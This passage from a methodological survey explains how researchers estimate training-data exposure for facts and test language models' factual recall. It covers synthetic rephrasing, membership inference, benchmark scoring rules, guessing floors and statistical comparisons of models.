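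Synthetic text probably matters more. Pretraining corpora now routinely include natural documents reworded by a language model, according to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Wang and Renda, 2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. If a developer has every page rewritten five times, exposure to each fact rises about equally, and the ranking of facts by exposure stays about the same. If the developer rewrites only selected pages, the ranking changes, and a search of the open web can't detect the change. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, a wholly synthetic corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. When asked about entities outside those articles, one model trained on this corpus declined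 to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a web-trained model.

The way a developer rewrites text matters as well as the amount. *AFCS* (2026) compares a method that writes new text around individual facts with WRAP, which rephrases documents. Both methods started from the same Wikipedia text and produced the same number of training tokens. On PopQA questions about the least-viewed subjects, the fact-based method led by almost 6 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and almost 8 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The two methods scored close to each other on the most-viewed subjects. Counting mentions of a fact in the source articles would give the same exposure estimate for either method.

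The correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 are therefore probably too optimistic for a current closed model, by an amount that nobody outside the developer can measure. Borrowed counts seem more reliable for sorting names into coarse frequency bands. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted names in Dolma and then tested models on relations that work in both directions, such as marriage. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model confirmed 71% of marriages when the question put the famous spouse (at least 100,000 occurrences) first, and 45% when it put the obscure spouse (under 1,000) first. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose corpora are closed, showed the same kind of asymmetry when names were grouped by their Dolma counts. That supports using borrowed counts to separate names whose frequencies differ a hundredfold, though a list of famous people might have worked just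 as well.

### Estimating frequency from open weights

Some developers keep the corpus secret but release the parameters. Merullo and colleagues tried to predict from the parameters how often a name occurs in the corpus.

When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and revises it layer by layer. Call the vector for the subject in a middle layer s, and the vector in the final layer from which the model produces "trumpet" o. The computation from s to o passes through many non-linear steps. For some relations, however, a simple formula comes close:

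o ≈ W × s + b,

with the same matrix W and the same vector b for every musician. Merullo and colleagues computed W and b from eight examples of each relation, by averaging how o changes in response to small changes in s.

Two scores measure how well the formula works. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula gives the same answer as the full model. Causality is the share of attempts in which using the formula to edit a subject's vector changes the model's answer to the intended one, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

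Causality was higher for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together more often (correlation 0.82). It averaged above 0.9 once the mean number of joint appearances passed about 1,100 for GPT-J, 2,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 4,400 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. This held at both early and late checkpoints.

Merullo and colleagues then worked in the other direction, training a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a name's count from these linearity scores, the model's accuracy and the probability that it gave the right answer. They tested it on relations left out of the training. For answers alone, such as "trumpet", about 70% of the predictions fell within a factor of ten of the true count. This is a wide range, since a prediction of 1,000 counts as right for anything from 100 to 10,000. Without the linearity scores, the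 predictions were barely better than always guessing the average.

The method transferred unevenly between models. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten when Merullo and colleagues fitted the forest on one model and applied it to the other.

| Quantity predicted | Fitted on | Applied to | Linearity scores | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's count | OLMo | GPT-J | 65% | 31% |
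| Answer's count | GPT-J | OLMo | 49% | 41% |
| Joint count of subject and answer | OLMo | GPT-J | 76% | 57% |
| Joint count of subject and answer | GPT-J | OLMo | 68% | 67% |

Joint counts look easier to predict only because they cluster around their average, so guessing the average already does well. Merullo and colleagues concluded that these signals are probably too weak to predict joint counts. This is a serious limitation because the joint count is the best predictor of recall. The transfer also required scaling by the ratio of the two models' training tokens, and developers of closed models often don't disclose how many tokens they trained on.

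Individual predictions can be very far off. The forest predicted that Boötes, the constellation that contains the star Arcturus, occurred 974,550 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the true count was 2,817. The name Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the forest predicted 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

Even a better forest's estimates would be circular, because they depend on how well the model represents and recalls the fact. A model that learns more from each statement will therefore appear to have had more exposure. The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many joint appearances as the larger one to reach the same linearity, so a forest fitted on the larger model would tend to underestimate the smaller one's exposure. Comparing the two models at equal estimated exposure would then hide part of the difference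 that the comparison was meant to find.

A researcher who can reach a model only through a chat service can ask it which of two entities is more popular. Mozafari and colleagues asked OLMo's instruction-trained models to compare pairs of entities, three times per pair, and turned the majority choices into a ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model's ranking had a correlation with the true counts of 0.80 overall, 0.31 among the rarest entities and 0.51 among the most common, slightly better than page views in all three cases. The answers are circular in the same way, so they are better for sorting facts within one model than for comparing models. They also cover only entities, and a model is unlikely to report reliably how many documents link Dante to Florence.

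### Inference from the probability of a text

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Shokri and colleagues, who trained "shadow models" to imitate the target model, some with the text and some without, and compared their outputs. Training many copies of a large language model is too expensive for most researchers, so the simplest tests use only the target's loss on the text, which is the average negative log of the probability it gave each token. Training lowers the loss on training text, so a low loss suggests that the model trained on the text.

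It may equally mean that the text is easy. A model can give "Dante was born in Florence, Italy" a low loss without ever having trained on that sentence, because "Italy" is almost certain after "Florence" and the rest is common phrasing. Roughly,

loss = difficulty of the text − effect of training on it,

and the test observes only the left-hand side. Abdallah and colleagues found that the probability that 22 models gave to entities' names had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views. That is some support for page views, but the same ambiguity applies, since a name made of ordinary words is also easier to predict.

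Nik Khah measured the loss signal on sentences from the middle of six novels, using the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and exact counts from its training corpus. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen training sentence has a lower loss than a randomly chosen sentence that isn't in the corpus, so 0.5 is chance level. It was 0.66 for sentences with 1–9 copies, 0.59 for 10–99 and 0.57 for 100–999, so it did not rise with a hundredfold increase in exposure. For twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, the score was 0.83, but fame may explain part of that.

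The choice of comparison sentences can also create a signal. Most of Nik Khah's comparison sentences were training sentences with one word swapped for a near-synonym. The original had the lower loss in over 90% of pairs, and the gap was about the same whether the original appeared in the corpus once or a hundred times. The gap mostly reflected the author's better choice of word. When Nik Khah compared the twelve famous lines with newly written modern sentences instead of one-word edits, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.94, but with only twelve lines that rise is within the margin of error.

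The standard remedy is to use a reference model to estimate the text's difficulty, then subtract that estimate. The ideal reference is the same model trained without the text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with this reference, a single pooled threshold caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Outsiders don't have such a reference for a closed model.

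Membership inference is a poor way to estimate exposure because it tests only one wording at a time, and exposure is the total over all wordings of a fact. Its main use here is to check whether a benchmark's exact questions leaked into the training data.

### Choosing a substitute and stating its uncertainty

1. Decide whether the study needs a closed model. To learn how exposure affects recall, a researcher can use an open model and count directly. Only a claim about a particular closed model requires a substitute.

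2. Decide whether the claim needs absolute counts. Within one model, a wrong scale shifts the whole recall curve sideways and leaves the order of the facts intact. Between two models, the same shift looks exactly like a difference in learning efficiency. EU summaries won't settle the scale, because developers report sizes only in broad bands, as Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, points out.

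3. Count documents that mention both subject and answer in at least two open corpora of different kinds, and scale the counts to a common size. Keep page views as a separate measure of fame to adjust for. If page views are the only measure available, call the result a popularity curve.

4. Test the substitute on an open model. For the same questions, compare the borrowed count with the true one, separately for rare and common facts, and record how often the substitute puts a fact in the wrong band. A correlation over all the facts together won't do, for the reason that the 0.76 for page views was misleading.

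5. Give each estimate a range at least as wide as the errors from that test. Suppose the Dante question has scaled counts of 300 and 900 in two corpora. Their geometric mean is about 520, and with a factor of three either way the range is roughly 170 to 1,600. Bands narrower than tenfold would promise more precision than this. The range also leaves out licensed and synthetic text, so the write-up should state that the true figure could lie outside it.

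6. Repeat the analysis with each corpus's counts in turn, and again with facts about heavily rewritten sources such as Wikipedia removed. If the conclusion changes, report both results. Use estimates that rely on the model's own behaviour only to sort facts within that model, never to equalise exposure between models.

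## Testing whether a model recalls a fact

A recall curve needs a recall score for each level of exposure, and that score depends heavily on the prompt and the scoring rule. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored either 95% or 62% on the same facts, depending on these choices.

### Format, sampling and grading

A closed-book question can be open-ended ("In what city was Dante born?") or multiple-choice, with options such as Florence, Siena, Pisa and Ravenna. Options turn the task into recognition, which is usually easier. In Calderon and colleagues' study, GPT-5 passed 74% of one group of questions when it had to produce the answer and 91% when it could pick from four options.

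A model choosing at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right, but repeating each question removes most of this luck. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times, put the right option in each position twice, and passed the model on a question only if more than half of its graded responses were correct. A random guesser would pass about 3% of the time. Repetition doesn't help when a model always picks the most famous option, so studies of exposure should use free-form answers.

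Repeated sampling matters most when the researcher wants to classify individual facts. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a single response has a 40% chance of being wrong. A recall curve averages over many facts, so the same number of samples is better spread across more facts. One response for each of 800 facts gives a more precise average than eight responses for each of 100.

Grading by exact match is easy but can reject correct answers. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) used a strict grader that expected a short answer. Of eight answers from a small DeepSeek model that it marked wrong in one test, three named the accepted answer in a full sentence. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) used a looser rule that accepts any response containing an accepted name, but this can accept wrong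 answers. For example, another of the eight DeepSeek answers mentioned Ramadi but gave Iraq as the location, and a search for "Ramadi" would have marked it correct.

A second language model can grade the responses. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each response correct, incorrect, partially correct or other, with "other" mostly used for non-answers. When they had GPT-5 grade 4,160 of the same responses, the two graders agreed on 98.2%. Two graders can make the same mistake, so it's still worth checking a sample by hand, with extra cases from the rarest facts.

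The treatment of the last two labels also affects the score. Calderon and colleagues leave them out:

grade = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses).

A model that declines seven times and answers correctly once gets a perfect grade. This hardly matters in their data, where fewer than 5% of responses were partial or other, but it could matter for a model that often declines. A later section covers how guesses and abstentions are scored.

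The remaining choice is whether to let the model reason step by step before answering. Scores with reasoning better reflect what users will get, but reasoning also lets the model work out facts it never encoded. A study of exposure should therefore use scores without reasoning as its main result and report scores with reasoning beside them.

### Encoded facts and recalled facts

Calderon and colleagues designed their benchmark, WikiProfile, to measure encoding and recall separately. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts whose answers were hard to guess and unlikely to change. The same model wrote the questions, then checked them against Google Search. They dropped a fact if any question about it was ambiguous, and kept 2,150 of the 5,000 candidates.

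Each fact has ten questions. One concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, whose bassist was Bobby Paterson.

- Two questions test encoding. The model gets the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, with a median length of 100 words. It must either continue the sentence ("along with bassist") or answer a question about it.
- Four test recall, without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two, the reversed questions, give the bassist and ask for the band. Each pair has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday English.
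- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues ran the encoding questions without reasoning, since a model might otherwise infer the answer. They ran the recall questions both with and without reasoning.

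The table gives results for five of the 13 models, as percentages of the facts tested.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
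| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts, but the share of facts that they encoded but couldn't recall also rose. When models built for reasoning used it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for leading models. The strongest models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones probably encode at least as much of Wikipedia.

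### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

Encoding requires one pass out of two, while knowledge requires four out of four. This difference would produce a gap even if the two kinds of question were equally hard.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly whenever it is asked about a certain fact, whatever the prompt. If passing a question takes at least five correct responses out of eight, the model passes each question about 59% of the time. It passes at least one of the two encoding questions 84% of the time, but all four recall questions only 12% of the time. The test would usually classify the fact as stored but not retrievable, even though the model is just as likely to answer correctly without the article as with it.

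The rule makes a large difference in published results. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded, or about 79% of all facts. That is 16 points below the share it encoded, compared with 34 points below when the reversed questions also count. For Gemini 3 Pro, leaving out the reversed questions narrows the gap from 26 points to 13. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since for about one fact in six, GPT-5 can supply the answer in the middle of the article but fails at least one of the two direct questions about it.

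The same rule exaggerates the difference between famous and obscure facts. GPT-5 encoded 91% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and recalled 53% of those, compared with 98% and 78% for the most-viewed fifth. Suppose a model passes any single question 95% of the time for famous facts and 88% for obscure ones, and each result is independent. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99.8% of famous facts and 98.6% of obscure ones, a gap of about one point. It would pass all four of four questions for 81% and 60%, a gap of 21 points. Real results aren't independent, since a model that fails one wording will often fail the other. If the four questions amount to only two independent tests, the 21-point gap shrinks to 13. The long-tail problem may still lie mostly in recall, but showing that would require comparing pass rates on individual questions for famous and obscure facts.

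Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry as deliberate. They argue that one success in a suitable context is enough to show that the parameters hold a fact, whereas a model that knows the fact should be able to answer any reasonable question about it. Leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when they raised the cut-off from 0.5 to require every graded response to be correct, so lucky borderline cases don't explain the high encoding figures. The encoding test also seems to miss few facts, because fewer than 0.5% were recalled without reasoning but not encoded. Resampling the eight responses changed the share of facts passed by no more than about half a percentage point either way.

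These checks don't address whether the article text itself helps a model guess. A hundred words about a Glasgow band may help a model retrieve "Bobby Paterson", which the encoding test is meant to detect, but they may also help it guess the name. Given the same passages, the smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of facts, so the passages don't give the answers away to every model, though larger models are also better at guessing.

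Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that using Wikipedia is a further limit. Developers favour it as training text, and other sites copy it. The search check also favours facts that are clearly documented on the web. An encoding rate of 95–98% on such facts doesn't extend to those in a town council's minutes or a specialist database, where a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model never had enough exposure to the fact.

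### Why reasoning recovers facts

Reasoning improves models' results on WikiProfile even though none of its questions needs a chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues illustrate possible explanations with the question of where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester). Reasoning might make the model's eight answers more varied, so that one happens to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from knowing that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there. Or writing about the band's early days might help the model recall a stored fact that it couldn't recall from the question alone.

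Calderon and colleagues reject the first explanation for models built to reason, because those models became more consistent with reasoning switched on. Their main evidence for the cueing explanation is that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model had failed to recall, but only 5–15% of the facts that it hadn't encoded. This comparison is weaker evidence for cueing than it seems because, as they acknowledge, a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably also lacks the related facts from which it might infer the answer.

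Some of the recovery may also be due to chance. A fact near the pass mark can fail in the run without reasoning and pass in the next run even if the model still doesn't reason. Running the test twice without reasoning would show how many facts recover from repetition alone, and a researcher can subtract that number from the gain.

### Reversed questions

A model that learned "Bobby Paterson was the bassist of Love and Money" may fail to answer "Who was the bassist of Love and Money?", a problem called the reversal curse. Among the facts that GPT-5 encoded but didn't recall directly, about half counted as failures only because of the reversed questions, and just under a quarter only because of the direct ones.

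The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice form. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them. The wrong options may explain part of this result. The question about Love and Money's bassist includes two tempting wrong options, the band's guitarist and its drummer. The reversed question includes Friends Again as a wrong option, but it also names Friends Again as the members' former group, so a model can rule it out without knowing the fact.

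Free-answer questions are hard to reverse fairly. "In what city was Dante born?" has one answer, but "Who was born in Florence?" has many, so the reversed question needs an extra clue to pick out one person. The clue may make the question easier, while having to produce a rarer name may make it harder.

He and colleagues avoided this problem by asking yes-or-no questions about relations that hold in both directions. As with the marriages in the previous section, OLMo 2 did better when the famous person came first. When the rarer name appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the corpus, it confirmed 79% of sibling pairs in that order and 68% in the other. The gap fell to about five points when the rarer name appeared 1,000–10,000 times, and to under one point at 10,000–100,000. When both names were common, order made no reliable difference in any of the four relations. He and colleagues suspect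 that common names appear more often as the subjects of sentences, so models get more training in continuing from them.

All their statements were true, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. They also counted a fact as recognised if the model said yes to any of up to 36 combinations of alternative names. Both choices raise the scores in both directions, but they would distort the comparison only if the model says yes more readily when a famous name comes first. The researchers could check this by adding false statements, such as one that names the wrong person as Diego Maradona's brother.

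The two studies may be compatible, even though only one found an asymmetry in recognition. The asymmetry that He and colleagues found generally shrank as the rarer name became more common, and very lopsided pairs are probably a minority in WikiProfile. Their result also shows a weakness in the relevant document count as a measure of exposure. The count for Diego and Raúl Maradona is the same whichever brother the question names, yet the chance of a right answer differs. A researcher should therefore record how common each name is along with the pair's count, and plot separate recall curves for the two directions.

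### Names, wording and earlier conversation

A model may recall a fact when a question uses one name for its subject but miss it when the question uses another. Nishida and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader from one title to another, such as from "NYT" to The New York Times. Their dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts and 15,888 questions that use an alternative name, spelling or common error for the subject and keep the rest of the question the same.

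Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Across 13 models, changes to a name's punctuation, capitals or accents reduced recall the least, while pseudonyms and other alternative names reduced it much more. Initials were especially hard. Nishida and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with a second wording of each question.

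The errors went in both directions. Asked which sport José García Castro played, Pythia answered baseball, but under his nickname, Pepillo II, it correctly answered soccer. Nishida and colleagues take such cases as evidence that an article's title isn't always the best name for retrieving a fact from a model. Some of these reversals may be guesses, though, since a model could answer soccer for an unfamiliar Spanish nickname.

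Such two-way changes help to explain why Calderon and colleagues found no effect of wording. Across 104 comparisons, pass rates for the wording close to the article and for the everyday wording didn't differ significantly, but the model may still have passed different facts under each, because gains on some facts can cancel losses on others. Their rewordings may also leave the names unchanged, as the one for Love and Money does, whereas Nishida and colleagues varied the names.

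The name in the question also affects which count to use for exposure. For Pythia-12B, accuracy rose with the number of mentions of the subject under all its names, even after Nishida and colleagues adjusted for mentions of the name used in the question (a partial correlation of 0.14). The count for that particular name added less (0.07), and almost nothing when the question used the article's title. It is therefore sensible to count all of a subject's names when the question uses the standard name. If the question uses a nickname, the researcher should record the nickname's count as well. These correlations are small and cover only the roughly one-seventh of questions whose names the entity linker found in the corpus.

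A stricter test requires a model to answer correctly under two wordings. Dutta and colleagues gave this test to eight models on 1,500 questions, and the models passed between 1.5% and 20.9% of them. The low pass rates can't be attributed to wording alone, because the models were small (at most 9 billion parameters) and ran in compressed form, many questions covered obscure facts, and the grader was strict.

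In their main experiment, the researchers pressed each model to accept a false answer to a question it had answered correctly, then asked the question again. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters gave the right answer 16 times with the whole conversation in its context, and 42 times when the researchers replaced the earlier exchange with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models weren't statistically reliable. Since earlier conversation can reduce at least one model's recall by more than half, a recall test should ask each question in a new conversation.

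A researcher who tests each fact with several names and wordings has to combine the results. The safest main score is the share of questions answered correctly, because adding another wording doesn't systematically change it. The score rises with added wordings if one correct answer is enough to count a fact as recalled, and falls if every answer must be correct. Reporting these two scores beside the main one shows how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

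### Setting a guessing floor

Some right answers come from guessing, and a researcher can estimate how many by asking about facts that the model can't have seen in training. For a model with an open corpus, the researcher can use questions whose answers the corpus doesn't support, as in the NanoKnow test described earlier. For a closed model, the researcher can ask about invented subjects or about events after the training data end. Later events are riskier, because developers may add text newer than the stated cut-off and some events are predictable.

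For each real question, the researcher replaces the subject with an invented one whose name has the same style, and keeps the accepted answer. For the Dante question, the subject becomes an invented poet with an Italian-sounding name, and the researcher counts how often the model still answers "Florence". The floor is how often the model gives the accepted answer across many such questions. It reflects clues in the name, the wording of the question and the model's tendency to give common answers. It doesn't reflect inference from related facts, because an invented subject has none.

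If the model guesses at the floor rate whenever it doesn't recall a fact, then

recalled share = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A score of 40% with a floor of 10% implies that the model recalled about 33% of the facts. A score of 12% with the same floor implies about 2%, but the true figure could easily be zero, because with 500 real and 500 invented questions, the difference between two scores near 10% has a margin of error of about four points.

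The floor should match the real questions closely. Questions about countries need their own floor because they are easy to guess, and so does each band of exposure, because models tend to guess common answers. A model may decline to answer questions about names it doesn't recognise, which would make the floor too low. Telling the model to give its best guess in both sets of questions reduces this problem, and the researcher should report how often it declined in each.

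The same method can test how much the article text helps a model guess in WikiProfile. The researcher would rename the band and its members in the passage and see how often a model still continued with "Bobby Paterson". By the formula, even a floor of 30% for GPT-5 would lower its encoded share only from 95% to 93%. Lowering the share to 76% would take a floor of about 80%, which is implausible for a bassist's name, though less so for a country. This calculation assumes that facts the model has encoded are no easier to guess than the others. Guessing could matter far more for small models. A floor of 10% would cut the encoded share of the smallest Gemma model from 14% to about 5%.

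## Comparing models at equal exposure

Once a researcher has an exposure count and a recall score for each fact, the simplest way to compare two models is to sort the facts into bands by exposure and compare recall within each band. In the hypothetical example below, two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Their training corpora differ, so a fact that is common in Model A's corpus may be rare in Model B's.

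| Exposure | Facts for A | A recalls | Facts for B | B recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 200 | 20% | 500 | 25% |
| Middle | 300 | 50% | 300 | 55% |
| Common | 500 | 80% | 200 | 85% |
| All | 1,000 | 59% | 1,000 | 46% |

B recalls more than A in every band but scores 13 points lower overall, because half of its facts are rare. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

### Splitting the gap

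To remove the difference in exposure, the researcher works out what B would score with A's mix of facts:

0.2 × 25% + 0.3 × 55% + 0.5 × 85% = 64%.

This is 18 points above B's actual score and 5 points above A's. B's 13-point deficit is therefore an 18-point loss from exposure, partly offset by a 5-point gain from recall.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed this kind of split in the 1950s to compare death rates between populations with different age profiles. In the version that Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe, each part uses the average of the two groups:

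exposure part = Σ (share for B − share for A) × (A's recall + B's recall) / 2

recall part = Σ (B's recall − A's recall) × (share for A + share for B) / 2

The sums run over the bands, and a model's share for a band is the fraction of its facts in that band. The formulas give −18 and +5 here too, because B leads by 5 points in every band.

If the lead varies between bands, the overall result depends on the mix. Suppose B recalled 40% of rare facts, 50% of middle ones and 80% of common ones, and so led only on rare facts. Its overall lead would be 4 points with A's mix, 10 with B's and 7 with Kitagawa's average. A researcher should choose the mix before seeing the results, and report recall in each band so that readers can apply a different mix.

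### Fitting a recall curve

Bands hide differences within them. If the rare band covers 1 to 50 documents, A's facts may cluster near 50 and B's near 5. A fitted recall curve avoids this by using each fact's own count. The usual choice is logistic regression on the logarithm of exposure:

P(recall) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₁₀ x − m))),

where x is the exposure, and the fitting procedure finds the m and b that make the observed answers most probable.

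The model recalls half the facts at an exposure of 10^m documents, where m is the midpoint. The slope, b, measures how quickly recall rises. Each tenfold increase in exposure multiplies the odds of recall (the ratio of recalled to missed facts) by e^b.

Suppose the three bands in the example centre on 10, 100 and 1,000 documents. A's midpoint is then 100 documents and its slope is about 1.4, so a tenfold increase in exposure quadruples the odds of recall, from 1:4 at 10 documents to 1:1 at 100 and 4:1 at 1,000. B has almost the same slope but a midpoint of about 65 documents, so it needs about a third fewer documents than A for the same recall, whatever the benchmark's mix of facts. If the slopes differed, the curves would cross, and the researcher would have to report the gap at several exposures.

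The basic formula runs from 0% to 100%, but models guess some answers correctly and miss some very common facts. Adding a floor and a ceiling to the formula keeps these cases from distorting the slope. Because log 0 is undefined, researchers can use facts with a count of zero to set the floor, or replace log(x) with log(1 + x).

Christoph and colleagues fitted a related curve to their eight models, which cover four designs at roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, the standard design for language models, while xLSTM and Mamba2 process text through a running memory. All eight trained on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia, so exposure contributes nothing to any gap between them, and the curve shows where they differ.

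For exposure, Christoph and colleagues counted the sentences that name both the subject and the answer. Their curve is

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

with a separate α for each model. A higher α means that the model gains more from each additional sentence. The formula gives 12% for a fact with no matching sentence, partly because the test lets the models choose among answer options. The table shows how the results change from the smaller to the larger model of each design.

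| Design | α | Correct, under 1,024 sentences | Correct, 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.084 → 0.098 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% |
| Llama | 0.103 → 0.120 | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 0.086 → 0.100 | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 0.087 → 0.106 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% |

The differences in the last column are weak evidence about size. The overall scores imply that only about 3% of the questions, or roughly 250, concern facts with 1,024 or more sentences, so each percentage has a margin of error of four or five points.

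The curve also fits these common facts badly. For the larger Llama model, the formula gives 62% at 1,024 sentences and 71% at 10,000, but the model got 85% of the common facts right. The other 97% of the facts dominate the fit, so α mostly measures how well a model learns rarer facts. Plotting the observed share in each band over the fitted curve would show this kind of misfit.

Christoph and colleagues also tested whether α depends on a benchmark's mix of rare and common facts. They drew two sets of 1,000 questions, one with 80% of its facts appearing in fewer than eight sentences and the other with 80% appearing in eight or more. The models' plain accuracy differed greatly between the two sets, while α changed the least of the three measures compared. This is good evidence that a fitted curve removes most of the effect of the mix when the models and the corpus stay the same, but weaker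 evidence that it does so for models trained on different corpora.

### Counting facts, not responses

A recall curve averages over facts, so the facts are the sampling unit. Treating 400 responses to one fact as 400 independent observations makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

A bootstrap gives a suitable interval for the difference between the models. The researcher draws 1,000 facts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, then refits both models' curves and records the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Each draw should keep the two models' answers to a fact together, because models tend to miss the same questions and pairing the answers usually narrows the interval. For plain scores, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired standard error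 as √(variance of the per-question differences / number of questions).

Without pairing, B's five-point lead in the example has a margin of error of about four points, so the real lead could be between one and nine points.

Questions about the same subject are not independent either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to widen the interval to account for this. If the 1,000 questions cover 100 subjects with ten questions each, and the gap between the models has a correlation of 0.3 across questions about the same subject, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large and the interval about 1.9 times as wide. B's lead would no longer be clearly above zero. A researcher using a bootstrap would resample whole subjects rather than individual questions.

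These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of facts. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about how well a model learns facts concern the wider population, so the intervals have to reflect how much accuracy would vary with a different sample of questions.

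A claim about a model design also needs repeated training runs. Christoph and colleagues trained each model once, with the same settings for every design, so resampling facts can't show whether Llama would still outperform Mamba2 with a new random starting point or with settings tuned to Mamba2.

### Equal counts and unequal difficulty

B's 5-point lead measures learning efficiency only if B's facts in each band are as hard as A's, and they may not be. Of B's 500 rare facts, at least 300 are not rare for A. If B's corpus contains less text about everything, those facts probably concern better-known subjects than A's rare facts do, and their answers may be easier to guess or infer. B could then lead in every band without learning more efficiently.

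One remedy is to add a measure of fame to the regression. Another is to use a mixed model, a regression that estimates how hard each question is as well as how capable each model is, since both models answer the same questions. NIST describes this method and demonstrates it on 22 leading models. A researcher can add log exposure to it. With only two models, each estimate of a question's difficulty rests on two answers, so testing several other models on the same questions helps.

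Facts can also differ in difficulty when their subject and answer appear together equally often. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) grouped facts by this count and found that, within each group, models did better when the answer appeared in a larger share of the subject's mentions. A film's director, for example, may appear in most passages about the film, while a basketball player's birthplace may appear in only a few passages about the player. The same count may also have less effect in a larger corpus, as the section on realistic training runs discusses.

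Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, combined these counts into a single measure:

I = P(s, o) × log₂ [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))],

where P(s), P(o) and P(s, o) are the shares of documents that contain the subject, the answer and both. The ratio in brackets compares how often the two names appear together with how often they would by chance. Jiang and colleagues took the logarithm of I and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which they call MI. To allow for model size, they then raised MI to the power 1 + 1/log₂ Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters.

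The tests covered 24 models, from 14 million to 176 billion parameters, and 12,671 facts, with counts taken from the corpora the models trained on. Each fact was asked about in 20 wordings, 20 times per wording. For Pythia-12B, the logarithm of the joint count explained 60% of the variance in accuracy, mutual information (MI) explained 85.3%, and a version of MI that includes model size explained 85.6%.

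These percentages describe averages over groups of facts with similar values, and averaging removes most of the variation among individual facts. For single facts, the typical error in predicted accuracy fell only from about 30 percentage points with the joint count to 27 with MI. The subject's and answer's own counts are worth including, but most of the uncertainty about any one fact remains.

The results do not show that the measure predicts differences in recall between models of different sizes. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, the adjusted value is 0.486 in the 14-million-parameter model and 0.491 in the 176-billion-parameter model, although their recall differs greatly. Jiang and colleagues fitted a separate line to each model's results after testing it, so the lines account for the effect of size. Predicting a new model's recall would require a single line that fits all models.

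Jiang and colleagues' most striking cases also have other explanations. Csepel SC, a Hungarian sports club, appears in 398 documents, 172 of which mention Budapest, and the model named Budapest as the club's headquarters in 65.5% of responses. Paris and Europe appear together in 3.8 million documents, but only 4.3% of responses placed Paris in Europe. They attribute the contrast to specificity. But a model could guess Budapest for a Hungarian club, and they acknowledge that it tends to complete "Paris is located in" with "France", which is also true.

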